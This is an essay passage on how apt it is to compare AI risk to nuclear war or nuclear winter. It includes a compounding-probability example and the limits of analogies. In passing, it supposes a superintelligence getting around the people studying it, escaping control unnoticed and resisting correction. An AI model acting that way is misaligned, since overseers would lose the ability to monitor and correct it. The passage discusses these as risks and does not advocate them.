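*Today's AI Threat*, a Stanford University article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls the extinction statement's comparison between AI and nuclear war misleadingly simple. It predicts that AI will disrupt global systems through uncertain chains of events, more like a nuclear winter than the sudden and extreme damage of a nuclear explosion. It cites disinformation and political polarisation as disruptions that have already begun. The article also warns that treating AI like a nuclear attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

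The criticism is a little unfair to the statement, which said that the risks deserved similar priority, not that they worked in the same way. But the comparison with nuclear winter helps to explain why experts disagree so much. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires five steps, each of which can happen only after the one before. Someone who gives each step a 90 per cent chance would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, while someone who gives each step a 50 per cent chance would put it at 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about each step produce a huge disagreement about the result, as they did with smoke from burning cities.

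The comparison fails in other ways. The main fear about superintelligence is that it would try to get around the people studying it, whereas smoke simply follows physical laws. Everyone would notice the war that started a nuclear winter, but an AI might escape control without anyone realising at first. Polarisation and disinformation are real problems, but they differ from the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and calling both a "nuclear winter" does not make either more likely.

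One could object that every such analogy misleads, because AI might pursue goals of its own and no earlier technology could. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity has the same weakness, since it assumes that AI will remain a tool, which the people giving the warnings dispute. Analogies can still help with narrower questions. Arms control is relevant to how countries might check that their rivals had stopped developing advanced AI, and nuclear winter to how errors multiply along a chain of estimates. Neither can show whether a superintelligence would resist correction.
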